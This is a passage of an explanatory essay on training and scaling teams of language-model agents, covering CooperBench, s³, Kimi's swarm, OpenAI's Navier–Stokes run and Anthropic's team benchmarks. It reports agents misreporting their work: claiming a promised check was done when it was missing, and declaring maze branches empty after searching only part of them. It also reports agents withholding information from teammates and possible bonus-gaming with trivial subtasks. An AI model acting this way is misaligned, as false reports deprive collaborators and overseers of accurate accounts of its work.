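| Broken commitments | 32 | An agent promises a check at certain lines and reports it finished, but the check is missing |
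| Poor communication | 26 | An agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer |

With only 50 cases, the order of the causes is uncertain. Khatua and colleagues suspect that wrong expectations partly result from training models to distrust claims they can't verify. Such distrust is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead a model, but an agent that can't see its partner's files has to rely on the partner's reports. The broken commitments show that distrusting a partner is sometimes justified too. The researchers suggest that agents exchange evidence, such as the exact definition of a function, instead of general assurances.

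Some pairs did coordinate well, although nothing in the prompt told them how. They divided the roles and confirmed the division, reserved particular lines for each agent, or settled a disagreement by offering two complete plans to choose from. Improving the prompt helped only slightly. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the models can coordinate but do so unreliably, and that training could make good coordination more common.

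The gap between pairs and single agents reflects more than a lack of social skill, because the pairs had to merge work that neither member could fully see, while the solo agent saw everything it changed. Expert programmers might also do worse under those conditions, but the study didn't test any. A pair that ran the merged code before finishing would probably catch some of the resulting errors. Both leading models date from 2025, so the scores are also weak evidence about models that have since trained with other agents.

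### When identical copies make the same choice

Given the same information, copies of one model tend to make the same choice, more so than human colleagues usually do. This helps them agree on a file format but makes it harder to divide up work.

Suppose two copies each have to choose between writing a parser and writing tests, and each chooses the parser with probability p. The chance that they make the same choice is

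p² + (1 − p)²

which is 50% when p = 0.5 and 82% when p = 0.9. The stronger the model's preference, the more often the copies collide. Even without any preference, sixteen copies choosing at random among sixteen tasks will cover only about ten of them on average.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily stop two copies from choosing the same task. If each predicts that the other will write the parser, both switch to the tests and duplicate each other's work again. The same thing happens if both announce a switch at the same moment. Two identical copies reasoning from identical information will make the same choice unless they use something that differs between them.

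The simplest way to keep two copies from choosing the same task is to number them. If the software tells one copy that it is agent 1 and the other that it is agent 2, both can follow the rule that agent 1 takes the first task. The copies can also choose at random and choose again after each collision, which takes two rounds on average. A third option is to give the task to whichever copy claims it first. Carlini's compiler project did this with Git, which rejected the later of two claims to the same task.

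Once copies differ in some such way, their similarity helps, because they are likely to think of the same rule for using the difference. A model that has only worked alone might work out such a rule, since the problem resembles an ordinary puzzle. But it would first have to recognise that the other agent is probably reasoning the same way, which solitary tasks never require. CooperBench partly avoids this problem by giving the agents different features to implement, but they still have to decide who will change code that both need.

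### Conventions that fail with strangers

Copies trained together can learn conventions for breaking ties, but those conventions may not work with agents they haven't trained with. Research on zero-shot coordination studies this problem of cooperating without having trained together. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it with a game in their 2020 paper on a method called Other-Play. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

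In self-play, where a model trains with copies of itself, the players might happen to settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time. A pair from another training run might settle on the seventh. If players from different runs are paired, the chance that they have settled on the same one of the nine levers is 1 in 9, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would do better if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, for a certain score of 0.9.

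Other-Play leads agents to that choice by shuffling the labels of equivalent options during training. One player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh, so a convention based on labels no longer earns a reward. The researchers also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did very well with their own teammates but poorly with agents from other training runs, because a hint about a colour could mean something different in each run. Agents trained with Other-Play did much better with partners they hadn't trained with.

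Copies of one language model can safely use arbitrary conventions if they work only with one another. Those conventions can cause problems when the team includes a person, another company's model or a newer version of the same model. Models trained alone at least share the conventions of ordinary human writing with all of these. Team training could replace some of those shared conventions with private shorthand, so a higher score among copies wouldn't prove that a model had become a better teammate in general.

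### Why developers may train for cooperation anyway

Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would train models to coordinate instead of assigning roles by hand. Claude Research, for example, had separate prompts for searching and for citations, and fixed instructions on how many subagents to use. Epoch AI compares such hand-written instructions to telling older models to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once models were trained to do it. Designers can't foresee every task, so Epoch AI thinks the agents should decide how many helpers to start, how to divide the work and how to settle conflicts. With enough computation and trial and error, they could learn to avoid mistakes such as starting 50 agents for a simple job.

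Epoch AI expected major announcements of models trained this way within a year or two, and Brown's interviews came 13 months later. The forecast was good, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning learned alone carries over to teamwork. Developers would have a reason to train copies together even if it carried over fairly well, because a modest improvement in teamwork may be worth the cost.

Controlled experiments could separate the two views more directly.

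| Test | Expected if solitary skills carry over | Expected if teamwork needs its own training |
|---|---|---|
| Give one version of a model more solitary training and another the same amount of team training | Both versions do about equally well in teams | The team-trained version does clearly better in teams |
| Track pairs and single agents as a model improves through solitary training | The pairs' shortfall shrinks | The shortfall remains or grows |
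| Replace useful messages with irrelevant ones of the same length | Useful messages help and irrelevant ones do little harm | Both kinds distract the model |
| Train on one kind of team task and test on unrelated ones | A little training is enough and helps widely | Each kind of task needs substantial practice |

Each test should include unfamiliar partners as well as copies, since success with copies alone might depend on conventions that only the copies share. The conversational models in Kim, Lai and colleagues' study would also be a useful starting point. If models trained to imitate dialogues did better in teams than models trained to imitate monologues that were equally accurate alone, then practising conversation within one chain of reasoning would have some value for separate agents working together.

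The answer may also lie between the two views. The successful pairs in CooperBench could already divide roles and make specific promises, but they seldom did. Brief team training might then produce a large improvement by making these existing skills more reliable.

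## Training copies to work as a team

Training a team is harder than training a lone reasoner such as R1-Zero, because many copies write text but the team gets only one result. If four agents write 20,000 tokens between them and solve the problem, the training software has to determine which tokens to reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is probably one reason Noam Brown found multi-agent behaviour so hard to train.

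### The credit problem

A single chain already has a mild form of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer the same reward, so a comma gets as much as the decisive step. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes an algorithm that gives more reward to tokens that strongly affect what the model writes next. With this algorithm, accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached about 56 to 58%, compared with about 50% for a standard method.

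In a team, the tokens also come from different agents. Suppose one agent finds the answer, a second checks it, a third repeats the first agent's work, and a fourth sends a false report that nobody reads. All four receive the same team reward, so training makes the false report more probable along with the discovery. Over many attempts these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out, since false reports should be more common in teams that fail, but larger teams need more attempts.

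For example, suppose each agent finds the answer with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and one agent learns something that raises its chance to 0.4. Alone, it would succeed ten percentage points more often. In a team of four, the success rate rises by only 3.4 points, because another agent often finds the answer anyway. In a team of sixteen, it rises by 0.05 points, so the improvement barely changes the reward.

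Rewarding each agent for its own success gives a clearer signal, but an agent gets no reward for telling its teammates what they need to know. Another option is to estimate how the team would have done without a given agent, either by running the team again without it or by training another model to predict the result. Hamid and colleagues' SPIRAL makes a similar estimate for chains that don't communicate.

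Giving copies different roles also makes their attempts harder to compare. R1-Zero's attempts can be compared fairly because they all start from the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* points out that in a team with roles, prompts differ by role and by turn. A reviewer may receive a nearly finished program in one attempt and a broken one in another, so its reward may depend more on the program it received than on how well it reviewed it.

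### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, avoids much of the problem by training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

The subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the training software treats their reports like search engine results. Only the orchestrator's own tokens receive credit, so training improves its decisions about when to delegate, what to delegate and how to use the results, but doesn't improve the subagents' work or reports. Moonshot argues that the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, because it can be right even if some did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Training all the agents at once could also be unstable, because the orchestrator would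 have to adapt to subagents that kept changing.

The reward has three terms:

reward = w₁ × subagents created + w₂ × subtasks finished + result

The last term measures success on the whole task. The weights w₁ and w₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the last term counts.

The first term prevents what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose that early in training it succeeds on 50% of tasks alone and on 45% when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. If the reward depends only on the result, it will learn to stop delegating before it has learned to delegate well. A bonus of 0.1 raises the average reward for delegating from 0.45 to 0.55, so the orchestrator keeps delegating and can get better at it. Once delegation succeeds on 60% of tasks, it earns more than working alone even without the bonus.

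By itself, that bonus would encourage the orchestrator to start dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The second term counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents finish. The orchestrator could still earn this second bonus by assigning trivial subtasks, and accuracy fell when Zheng and colleagues rewarded branching. Both are good reasons to let the two bonuses fade.

Moonshot also limits how long a team may work. It measures this in critical steps, which are the longest path counted in actions instead of tokens:

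critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one more step to write the answer. The total is 54 steps, of which 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask between two subagents, at 15 steps each, the total stays at 54 but the critical steps fall to 17. Starting ten more subagents would not reduce the critical steps unless they took over some of the slowest subagent's work.

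The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to divide the work. They include searching many independent sources, reading long documents and downloading large numbers of files, all of which are hard for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts never include an instruction to divide the work, but the orchestrator learns to do so because it earns reward on these tasks. The training therefore gives little evidence about jobs that are harder to divide.

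### What Moonshot's swarm gained

The table shows K2.5's scores on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp requires long searches for hard-to-find information, WideSearch requires collecting many facts, and the third is a set that Moonshot designed for swarms.

| Benchmark | Swarm (%) | One agent (%) | One agent that clears its history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4 | 60.6 | 74.9 |
| WideSearch | 79.0 | 72.7 | – |
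| Moonshot's swarm tasks | 58.3 | 41.6 | – |

The last column explains most of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp. In the ordinary single-agent test, a task counted as a failure if its text exceeded the 256,000-token context window. Simply discarding the whole history whenever it got too long raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, leaving the swarm only 3.5 points ahead. The swarm's main advantage on this benchmark was therefore probably that it spread the text over many context windows. The single agent wasn't tested with this method on WideSearch, so the swarm's lead there may also come partly from its larger total context.

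The gain in speed is clearer. The swarm took from a third to less than a quarter of the single agent's time to reach a given score on WideSearch. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time nearly quadrupled, while the swarm's grew more slowly. But Moonshot limited only critical steps and didn't limit total computation. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent up to 100, so a swarm with many subagents could do far more work than its number of critical steps reflects.

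These tests compare a trained swarm with a single agent, not with the same swarm before training, so they don't separate the benefit of learning to delegate from the benefit of having subagents at all. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, which is consistent with the orchestrator learning to delegate well, but the bonus for creating subagents would have increased parallel work anyway.

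K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* names the same training method. On BrowseComp, Kimi reports 86.3% for the new swarm and 83.2% for a single agent that clears its history, a lead of 3.1 points, which is about the same as before. The single K2.6 agent also outscored the K2.5 swarm, so on this benchmark upgrading the model helped more than using a swarm. The higher limits may matter more for larger jobs. In one such job, K2.6 used 100 subagents to match a CV to 100 job openings and write a separate version for each.

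### Training peers without roles

Moonshot's subagents depend on what they learned before swarm training began. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) instead trained every member of the team. Their method, s³ ("Simple Scaling of Swarms"), has no orchestrator, roles or order of speaking.

A team consists of N copies of one model, called agents, each with its own history and its own copy of the task. An agent can't see its teammates' reasoning or tool results. It can message one teammate or all of them and read the messages it has received, but it doesn't have to do either. The software notifies an agent that a message is waiting without showing its contents. It runs the model for at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so that one agent doesn't hold up the others, and delivers these notices between runs.

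In each attempt, the agents get random names between agent_1 and agent_64 and see their teammates in a shuffled order. This prevents them from learning conventions such as "agent 3 always collects the results", as shuffled labels do in Other-Play.

The team reward is

R = S × (1 − c × share of the token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and c is 0.25. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875, and one that uses all of it earns 0.75. A failed team earns nothing, however few tokens it used, because charging failures for tokens would teach struggling teams to give up early. The reward doesn't grow with the number of agents who find the answer, so an extra agent is worth having only if it makes success more likely or cheaper.

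Eight teams attempt each problem, and the software compares each team's reward with the group's average, as in R1-Zero's training. Suppose two of the eight succeed, using 20% and 40% of their allowances. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, and the other six teams get 0. The scores are about +1.79 and +1.67 for the successful teams and −0.58 for the rest. Every token a team's members wrote, whether in reasoning, a message or an action, gets that team's score.

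The method relies on useful behaviour being more common in the teams that succeed, rather than identifying which agent deserved the credit. Behaviour that all eight teams share cancels out. The method also avoids unfair comparisons between roles and turns, because whole teams start from equivalent positions. The messages an agent receives affect what it writes, but training doesn't teach it to reproduce them.

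### Two tasks that grow differently

Jha and colleagues chose one task that a team can solve only by talking and one that any member could solve alone. In the first, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, written as a word, and somebody has to submit the complete sorted list. For an agent to have the whole list, N − 1 numbers must reach it. If each transfer works with probability q, independently of the others, that agent's chance is

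q^(N − 1)

If each transfer works 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the chance that one agent has everything is 73% in a team of four and 21% in a team of sixteen. To raise that chance to 95%, each transfer must work 98.3% of the time in a team of four and 99.7% in a team of sixteen.

The team is more likely to succeed than any single agent, because any agent may submit the list. Its chance of success is at most N × q^(N − 1), or 1 if that is smaller. With q = 0.9, this formula allows a chance of up to 100% for 16 agents, but only about 8% for 64. Adding agents therefore eventually makes success less likely unless communication becomes more reliable.

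The other task is to find the exit from a maze. Adding agents helps here even if they work independently, and the best-of-N formula applies. If each agent finds the exit with probability 0.3, at least one of four succeeds 76% of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds 99.7% of the time. Communication therefore has less room to improve the success rate as the number of agents grows.

### Learning to share or to stay silent

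For the number task, Jha and colleagues used teams of four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Before training, the teams succeeded 1.6% of the time. The table shows their success rate after 200 training steps.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 93.2 |
| Imitating the model's own successful teams | 34.9 |
| Individual reward | 12.5 |

Training by imitation did much worse than training with the team reward, although both used the same number of attempts. A model trained by imitation learns to copy everything a successful team wrote, including redundant messages, and learns nothing from failed attempts.

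Early in training with the team reward, about half of the teams had a member that never sent its number. Agents later broadcast their numbers repeatedly, but by the end about 80% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent. An agent's first stretch of reasoning shrank from at least 700 words to 65, so it sent its number almost immediately. Most remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received every number.

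The prompt described what the agents had to exchange and included an example of a broadcast, so they didn't invent this routine from nothing. The jump from 1.6% to 93.2% shows that training can produce reliable teamwork. It doesn't show that every model needs training, because a larger model might have followed the same instructions without it.

Individual rewards had the opposite effect. An agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, and sending its number helped only the others. More and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers first, and many never sent their own. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for those that did, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about six percentage points less often. If two members of a team both withhold their numbers, nobody can complete the list.

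The silent agents don't seem to have calculated this. They mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they wrote that they planned to send their number. Many had received a notice of a new message before finishing their first stretch of reasoning, turned to their inbox and never returned to the plan. Training under individual rewards apparently strengthened that habit because it didn't harm the agent.

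### Searching a maze together

The maze experiment used Qwen3-1.7B. The maze has 391 rooms, 13 junctions with three doors each, and 27 possible exits. Each junction is ten moves from the next. A complete search can take 780 moves, which is usually more than an agent can make with its 8,192 tokens. Every agent sees the doors in the same order, so copies with similar habits tend to search the same branch.

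Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated scripted explorers in a smaller maze. The explorers announced which branches they were taking and which they had finished. Models trained to work alone imitated the same kind of search without messages. The table shows how often at least one of four agents found the exit in the larger maze.

| Training | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
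|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Trained alone, best-of-4 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| Team reward, with messages but no scripted examples | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Trained alone without scripted examples, best-of-4 | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Teams that could send messages did 19 points better than teams that couldn't, but this gap overstates the value of communication because the silent teams did even worse than copies trained alone. Members of the silent teams favoured the first door and so searched the same rooms, while copies trained alone spread their first moves almost evenly over the three doors. The communicating teams beat the copies trained alone by 9.4 points, a lead that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making two comparisons.

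Most of the teamwork also came from the scripted examples. Reinforcement learning raised the communicating team's success by only 4.7 points, and the agents kept using the two kinds of message they had learned from the examples. Without those examples, the team did no better than independent copies. This probably also helps explain why individual rewards worked as well as team rewards here. The agents had already learned to share information, and a report from a teammate could help any of them reach the exit first.

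The agents still coordinated imperfectly. All four announced a branch before reading any messages, and 40% of these first announcements duplicated a teammate's. If a duplicate means a repeat of an earlier announcement, random choices among three doors would produce the same rate. With four agents and three doors, one repeat in four is unavoidable, but the agents could have got close to that rate by having the agent with the lowest-numbered name choose the first door. Only 14% of later announcements were duplicates, because by then the agents had read one another's messages.

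False reports did more damage. Some agents declared a branch empty after seeing half of it or less, and 13% of those branches contained the exit. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, while other teams succeeded 89% of the time. Under a team reward, such a report hurts its sender as much as everyone else, but reinforcement learning reduced the share of teams affected only from about 12% to 10%, barely more than the margin of error. This is the credit problem again, since most teams with a false report still succeeded, and the report then received the same reward as everything else the team did.

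### More agents than in training

Jha and colleagues trained the agents only in teams of four but also tested them in teams of up to sixteen. The table shows by how many percentage points the teams trained with the team reward led.

| Agents | Numbers: lead over imitation | Maze: lead over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | −8.3 |
| 2 | – | +4.7 |
| 4 | +58.3 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +79.7 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +52.6 | +0.5 |
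| 12 | +17.7 | −1.6 |

In the maze, the lead at six agents is statistically significant even after the correction. From eight agents on, independent copies nearly always found the exit, so communication could add little. It mainly allowed groups to be smaller, as four communicating agents did almost as well as six independent ones. The first row suggests a drawback to team training, because a copy trained in a team did worse on its own than a copy trained alone.

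With numbers, the routine still worked in larger teams but was less reliable. Eight agents succeeded about 55% of the time, against 2% for imitation, and the paper's claim that its teams solve over 25 times as many problems comes from this comparison. The formula for one recipient would predict about 84% if each transfer had stayed as reliable as the four-agent result implies. The agents therefore had more trouble with each number as the list grew, perhaps because they had never tracked more than three teammates. Every method did poorly with sixteen agents.

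These results come from two tasks, two small models and a single training run per condition. The margins of error come from testing each trained model six times on the same 32 problems, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. That variation matters more for the modest lead on the maze task than for the much larger lead on the number task.

The experiment also doesn't show how well solitary training prepares a model to work in a team, because the copies trained alone always worked without messages. Giving them the messaging tools at the end would have tested this directly.

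### Training a whole organisation

Avalon-M1 trains all the agents together, as s³ does, but puts one agent, the chief executive, in charge, as Kimi's swarm does. It is also far larger than the s³ models, with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. Jha and colleagues have a stake in criticizing it because they compare it with their own method, but their criticisms concern the design of the experiment and matter for interpreting its results.

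Avalon's training adds up the rewards for all the agents' texts and penalises an organisation that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. Like Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents, this penalty discourages the chief executive from doing everything alone, but it could also encourage hiring agents that contribute little. By contrast, s³ rewards only the team's best outcome.

Before reinforcement learning, the Avalon model learned from records of another model, GLM-5.2, and the published results don't separate the effects of the two stages. Its developers also didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. When one agent without team training thought for longer, using as many tokens as the organisation, it achieved about three-fifths of the organisation's gain. The remaining two-fifths might come from teamwork, or from practice on tasks that a single agent could also have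 learned from.

Team training may not always need hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), fixed teams of agents learned from their earlier work together, developing strategies for dividing roles, sharing information and organising discussion. They learned these strategies from only 15 mathematics problems and 25 graduate-level knowledge questions, then used them unchanged on new benchmarks.

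On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7%. Their strongest member scored 48.8% alone and 58.7% with as much computation as the team. If the teams had solved only the problems that at least one member solved independently, they would have scored 59.0%, so they must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone. These figures don't show how the same teams would have done without the learned strategies, but they make it more plausible that a little practice can bring out skills the agents already have.

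The gains varied widely across eight benchmarks and tended to be larger where a team was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

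## What happens as the number of copies grows

Jha and colleagues tested teams of up to sixteen small models. In September 2026, OpenAI used a group about 600 times as large to solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI hasn't repeated this with fewer agents, so most of the evidence on what each extra agent adds comes from Anthropic, which has tested teams of up to 100.

### From Euler to Navier–Stokes

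The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, works against this by smoothing out the motion. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official problem can be solved by proving either that flows stay smooth (versions A and B) or that they can break down (versions C and D).

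OpenAI started on September 1, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it.

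One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even if no outside force acts on the fluid.

This success persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and later switched them to a further trained version of the model. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.

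The group that found the solution had received such a prompt and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write out and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof establishes versions C and D, showing that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity under a smooth force while its total energy stays finite.

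The run combined several arrangements from earlier sections. Agents within a group exchanged messages as peers, while the groups stayed separate until Codex merged their findings, much as PaCoRe merges conclusions between rounds. People decided when to merge the findings and where to move agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what 10,000 agents can organise without help.

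### What the totals imply

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. The average is

130,000,000,000 / 2,700,000 ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

This figure is the total amount of text the agents wrote divided by the number of messages they sent, so on average an agent reasoned at length between messages. It is about as much as the PaCoRe model wrote in one complete chain on a contest problem. On all the other problems combined, the agents wrote about 170 billion tokens and sent 2.2 million messages, or about 77,000 tokens per message. The agents on Navier–Stokes therefore sent more messages relative to how much they wrote.

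If 10,000 agents had done all the work on Navier–Stokes, each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, one every 20 minutes. These figures are rough because other groups also worked on the problem and the number of agents changed during the run.

A single chain at 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. At that speed, one agent can write at most 32 million tokens in 88 hours, so the longest path contained at most about one token in 4,000, a far smaller share than in Avalon-M1's tests. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agents wasted less effort, because much of the text may have gone into approaches that failed, and OpenAI doesn't report how many agents contributed to the final proof.

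Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said the solution cost "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The calculation leaves out the cost of the tokens the model read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run.

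The Euler proof took 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents working for 50 hours), while the larger run took 880,000 (10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours). But the larger group had the Euler proof to build on, so the two runs don't show how the difficulty of a problem affects the number of agents it needs.

### How much the swarm contributed

Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the new model. Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive.

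Credit for a result is hard to divide when the result needs two things at once. Suppose one copy of the new model would have failed to find the proof in 88 hours, and 10,000 copies of an older model would also have failed. Then both the new model and the number of copies were necessary, and no percentage describes their shares of the credit. Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that one copy would have found the proof eventually, and that using many copies only saved time.

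The Euler run gives Brown's view some support, since a group one-hundredth the size settled a major question with the same family of models. The groups working on Navier–Stokes also differed in size, but they had different prompts and versions of the problem, so we could learn little about the effect of size by comparing them. In a proper test, groups of 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents would get the same model and starting material, and the smaller groups would run for longer.

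Other people's work may also have helped. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. Any such help would be another contribution unrelated to the number of agents.

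### Anthropic's measured curves

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on its tests, with each major model. Several of the 2026 cards compare a single agent with teams of agents running the same model. One test is BrowseComp, the questions about hard-to-find facts that Moonshot also used. The other is ProgramBench, in which agents receive a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and have to write a program that behaves the same way. Anthropic counts only 166 of the 200 programs in ProgramBench because the originals of the other 34 don't reliably pass the hidden tests.

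In the main kind of team, all members see the whole task and have the same tools. They can message one another or wait for a message, and a lead agent submits the answer. On ProgramBench, each agent works in its own copy of the project and shares code through Git. The table combines results from Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Model | Agents in the team | Speed compared with one agent |
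|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 times |
| ProgramBench | Opus 5 | 5 | 2.2 times |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5 times |
| BrowseComp | Opus 5 | 5 | 5.6 times |
| BrowseComp | Opus 5 | 10 | 5.9 times |

For ProgramBench, the table compares the times needed to reach an average score of 0.6, where 1 means passing every hidden test. For BrowseComp, it compares the average times for complete runs. Anthropic calculated the times from token counts and tool running times, as in Avalon-M1's tests. A team's time is that of its slowest member. If the tool time leaves out waiting for messages, the teams' real times would be longer, because one agent may be unable to start until another has finished.

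The fivefold gains on BrowseComp depend on how Anthropic set the token limits. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens on a question, while each member of a team could use only 1 million. The single agent could therefore work much longer on very hard questions, which raised its average time. When Anthropic compared individual questions for Opus 4.8, the team of five was no faster on those that earlier Claude models had always answered correctly. On questions that the earlier models got right less than half the time, the team was typically about three times as fast.

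The teams stopped sooner without losing accuracy. The team of five Opus 4.8 agents had half as many tokens available as the single agent but scored 85.4%, against the single agent's 84.3%. With Opus 5, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. But doubling the team from five to ten made it only about 5% faster and cost more.

On ProgramBench, the three Opus 4.8 agents were ahead of the single agent for most of the run, but then all the curves levelled off at about the same score, which the team had reached sooner. With Opus 5, the highest final score came from a different arrangement, in which a lead agent could start any number of subagents.

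A larger budget alone might explain that higher score. In a separate test, Anthropic ran one Opus 5 agent for five consecutive sessions of up to a million tokens each. Each new session started with an empty context and the code from the previous one. The agent passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first session and 93% after the fifth. Anthropic used another configuration of the model for the team tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but one agent can evidently write better programs with a team-sized budget if it has time to use it.

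Anthropic tested larger teams with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and the gains beyond that were much smaller. When the agents had two hours, a team of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30. Given more time, the smaller teams caught up. A team of 100 may therefore be worth the money for someone who needs the answer in two hours, but ten agents can probably reach the same answer by the next day.

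### Measuring the loss with λ

Economists have a simple way of describing such losses in human teams. If N workers do a job together, their joint speed compared with one worker is

joint speed = N^λ

where λ, the parallelisability exponent, is usually between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, twice as many workers finish in half the time. If λ = 0, extra workers make no difference. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it falls when workers duplicate one another's efforts or get in each other's way.

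The job takes 1/N^λ of one worker's time, and N workers are busy throughout. The total labour, again compared with one worker, is therefore

total labour = N × 1/N^λ = N^(1−λ)

The table shows both quantities for two values of λ.

| Agents | Speed, λ = 0.5 | Labour, λ = 0.5 | Speed, λ = 0.7 | Labour, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 7.9 |
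| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | about 630 | 16 |

With λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents finish a job 100 times as fast as one agent but use 100 times as much labour. With λ = 0.7, they finish it about 630 times as fast and use about 16 times as much labour. The same difference in λ matters much less in a team of ten.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He considers this "very much in line" with economists' estimates for human teams. Understanding AI quotes the range without the data or calculation behind it, so it's hard to judge how well it applies to other models or much larger swarms.

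Anthropic's ProgramBench results allow a rough check. Solving the formula for the exponent gives

λ = log(joint speed) / log(N)

The exponent is log(1.8) / log(3), or about 0.53, for three Opus 4.8 agents and log(2.2) / log(5), or about 0.49, for five Opus 5 agents. Both values are close to the bottom of Ord's range, although they come from different models and a single kind of task. The BrowseComp speed-ups can't be used this way because the token limits differed. They would imply an exponent above 1 for five Opus 5 agents, which would mean that working together made each agent more productive.

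Tests with small teams also can't show whether λ stays the same as a team grows. Amdahl's law with a serial share of one third fits the ProgramBench results almost as well as a constant λ, giving speed-ups of 1.8 for three agents and 2.1 for five. But Amdahl's law implies that no team, however large, could be more than three times as fast as one agent, while λ = 0.5 implies that 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast.

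If Ord's range held for the Navier–Stokes run, one copy would have needed between one and about six years to do what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours. This also assumes that a lone agent could keep making progress for years despite its limited context window. A thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days, and would have used a third to a half as many agent-hours as the 10,000 did. Brown's guess is compatible with Ord's estimate if finishing about two weeks later counts as doing nearly as well.

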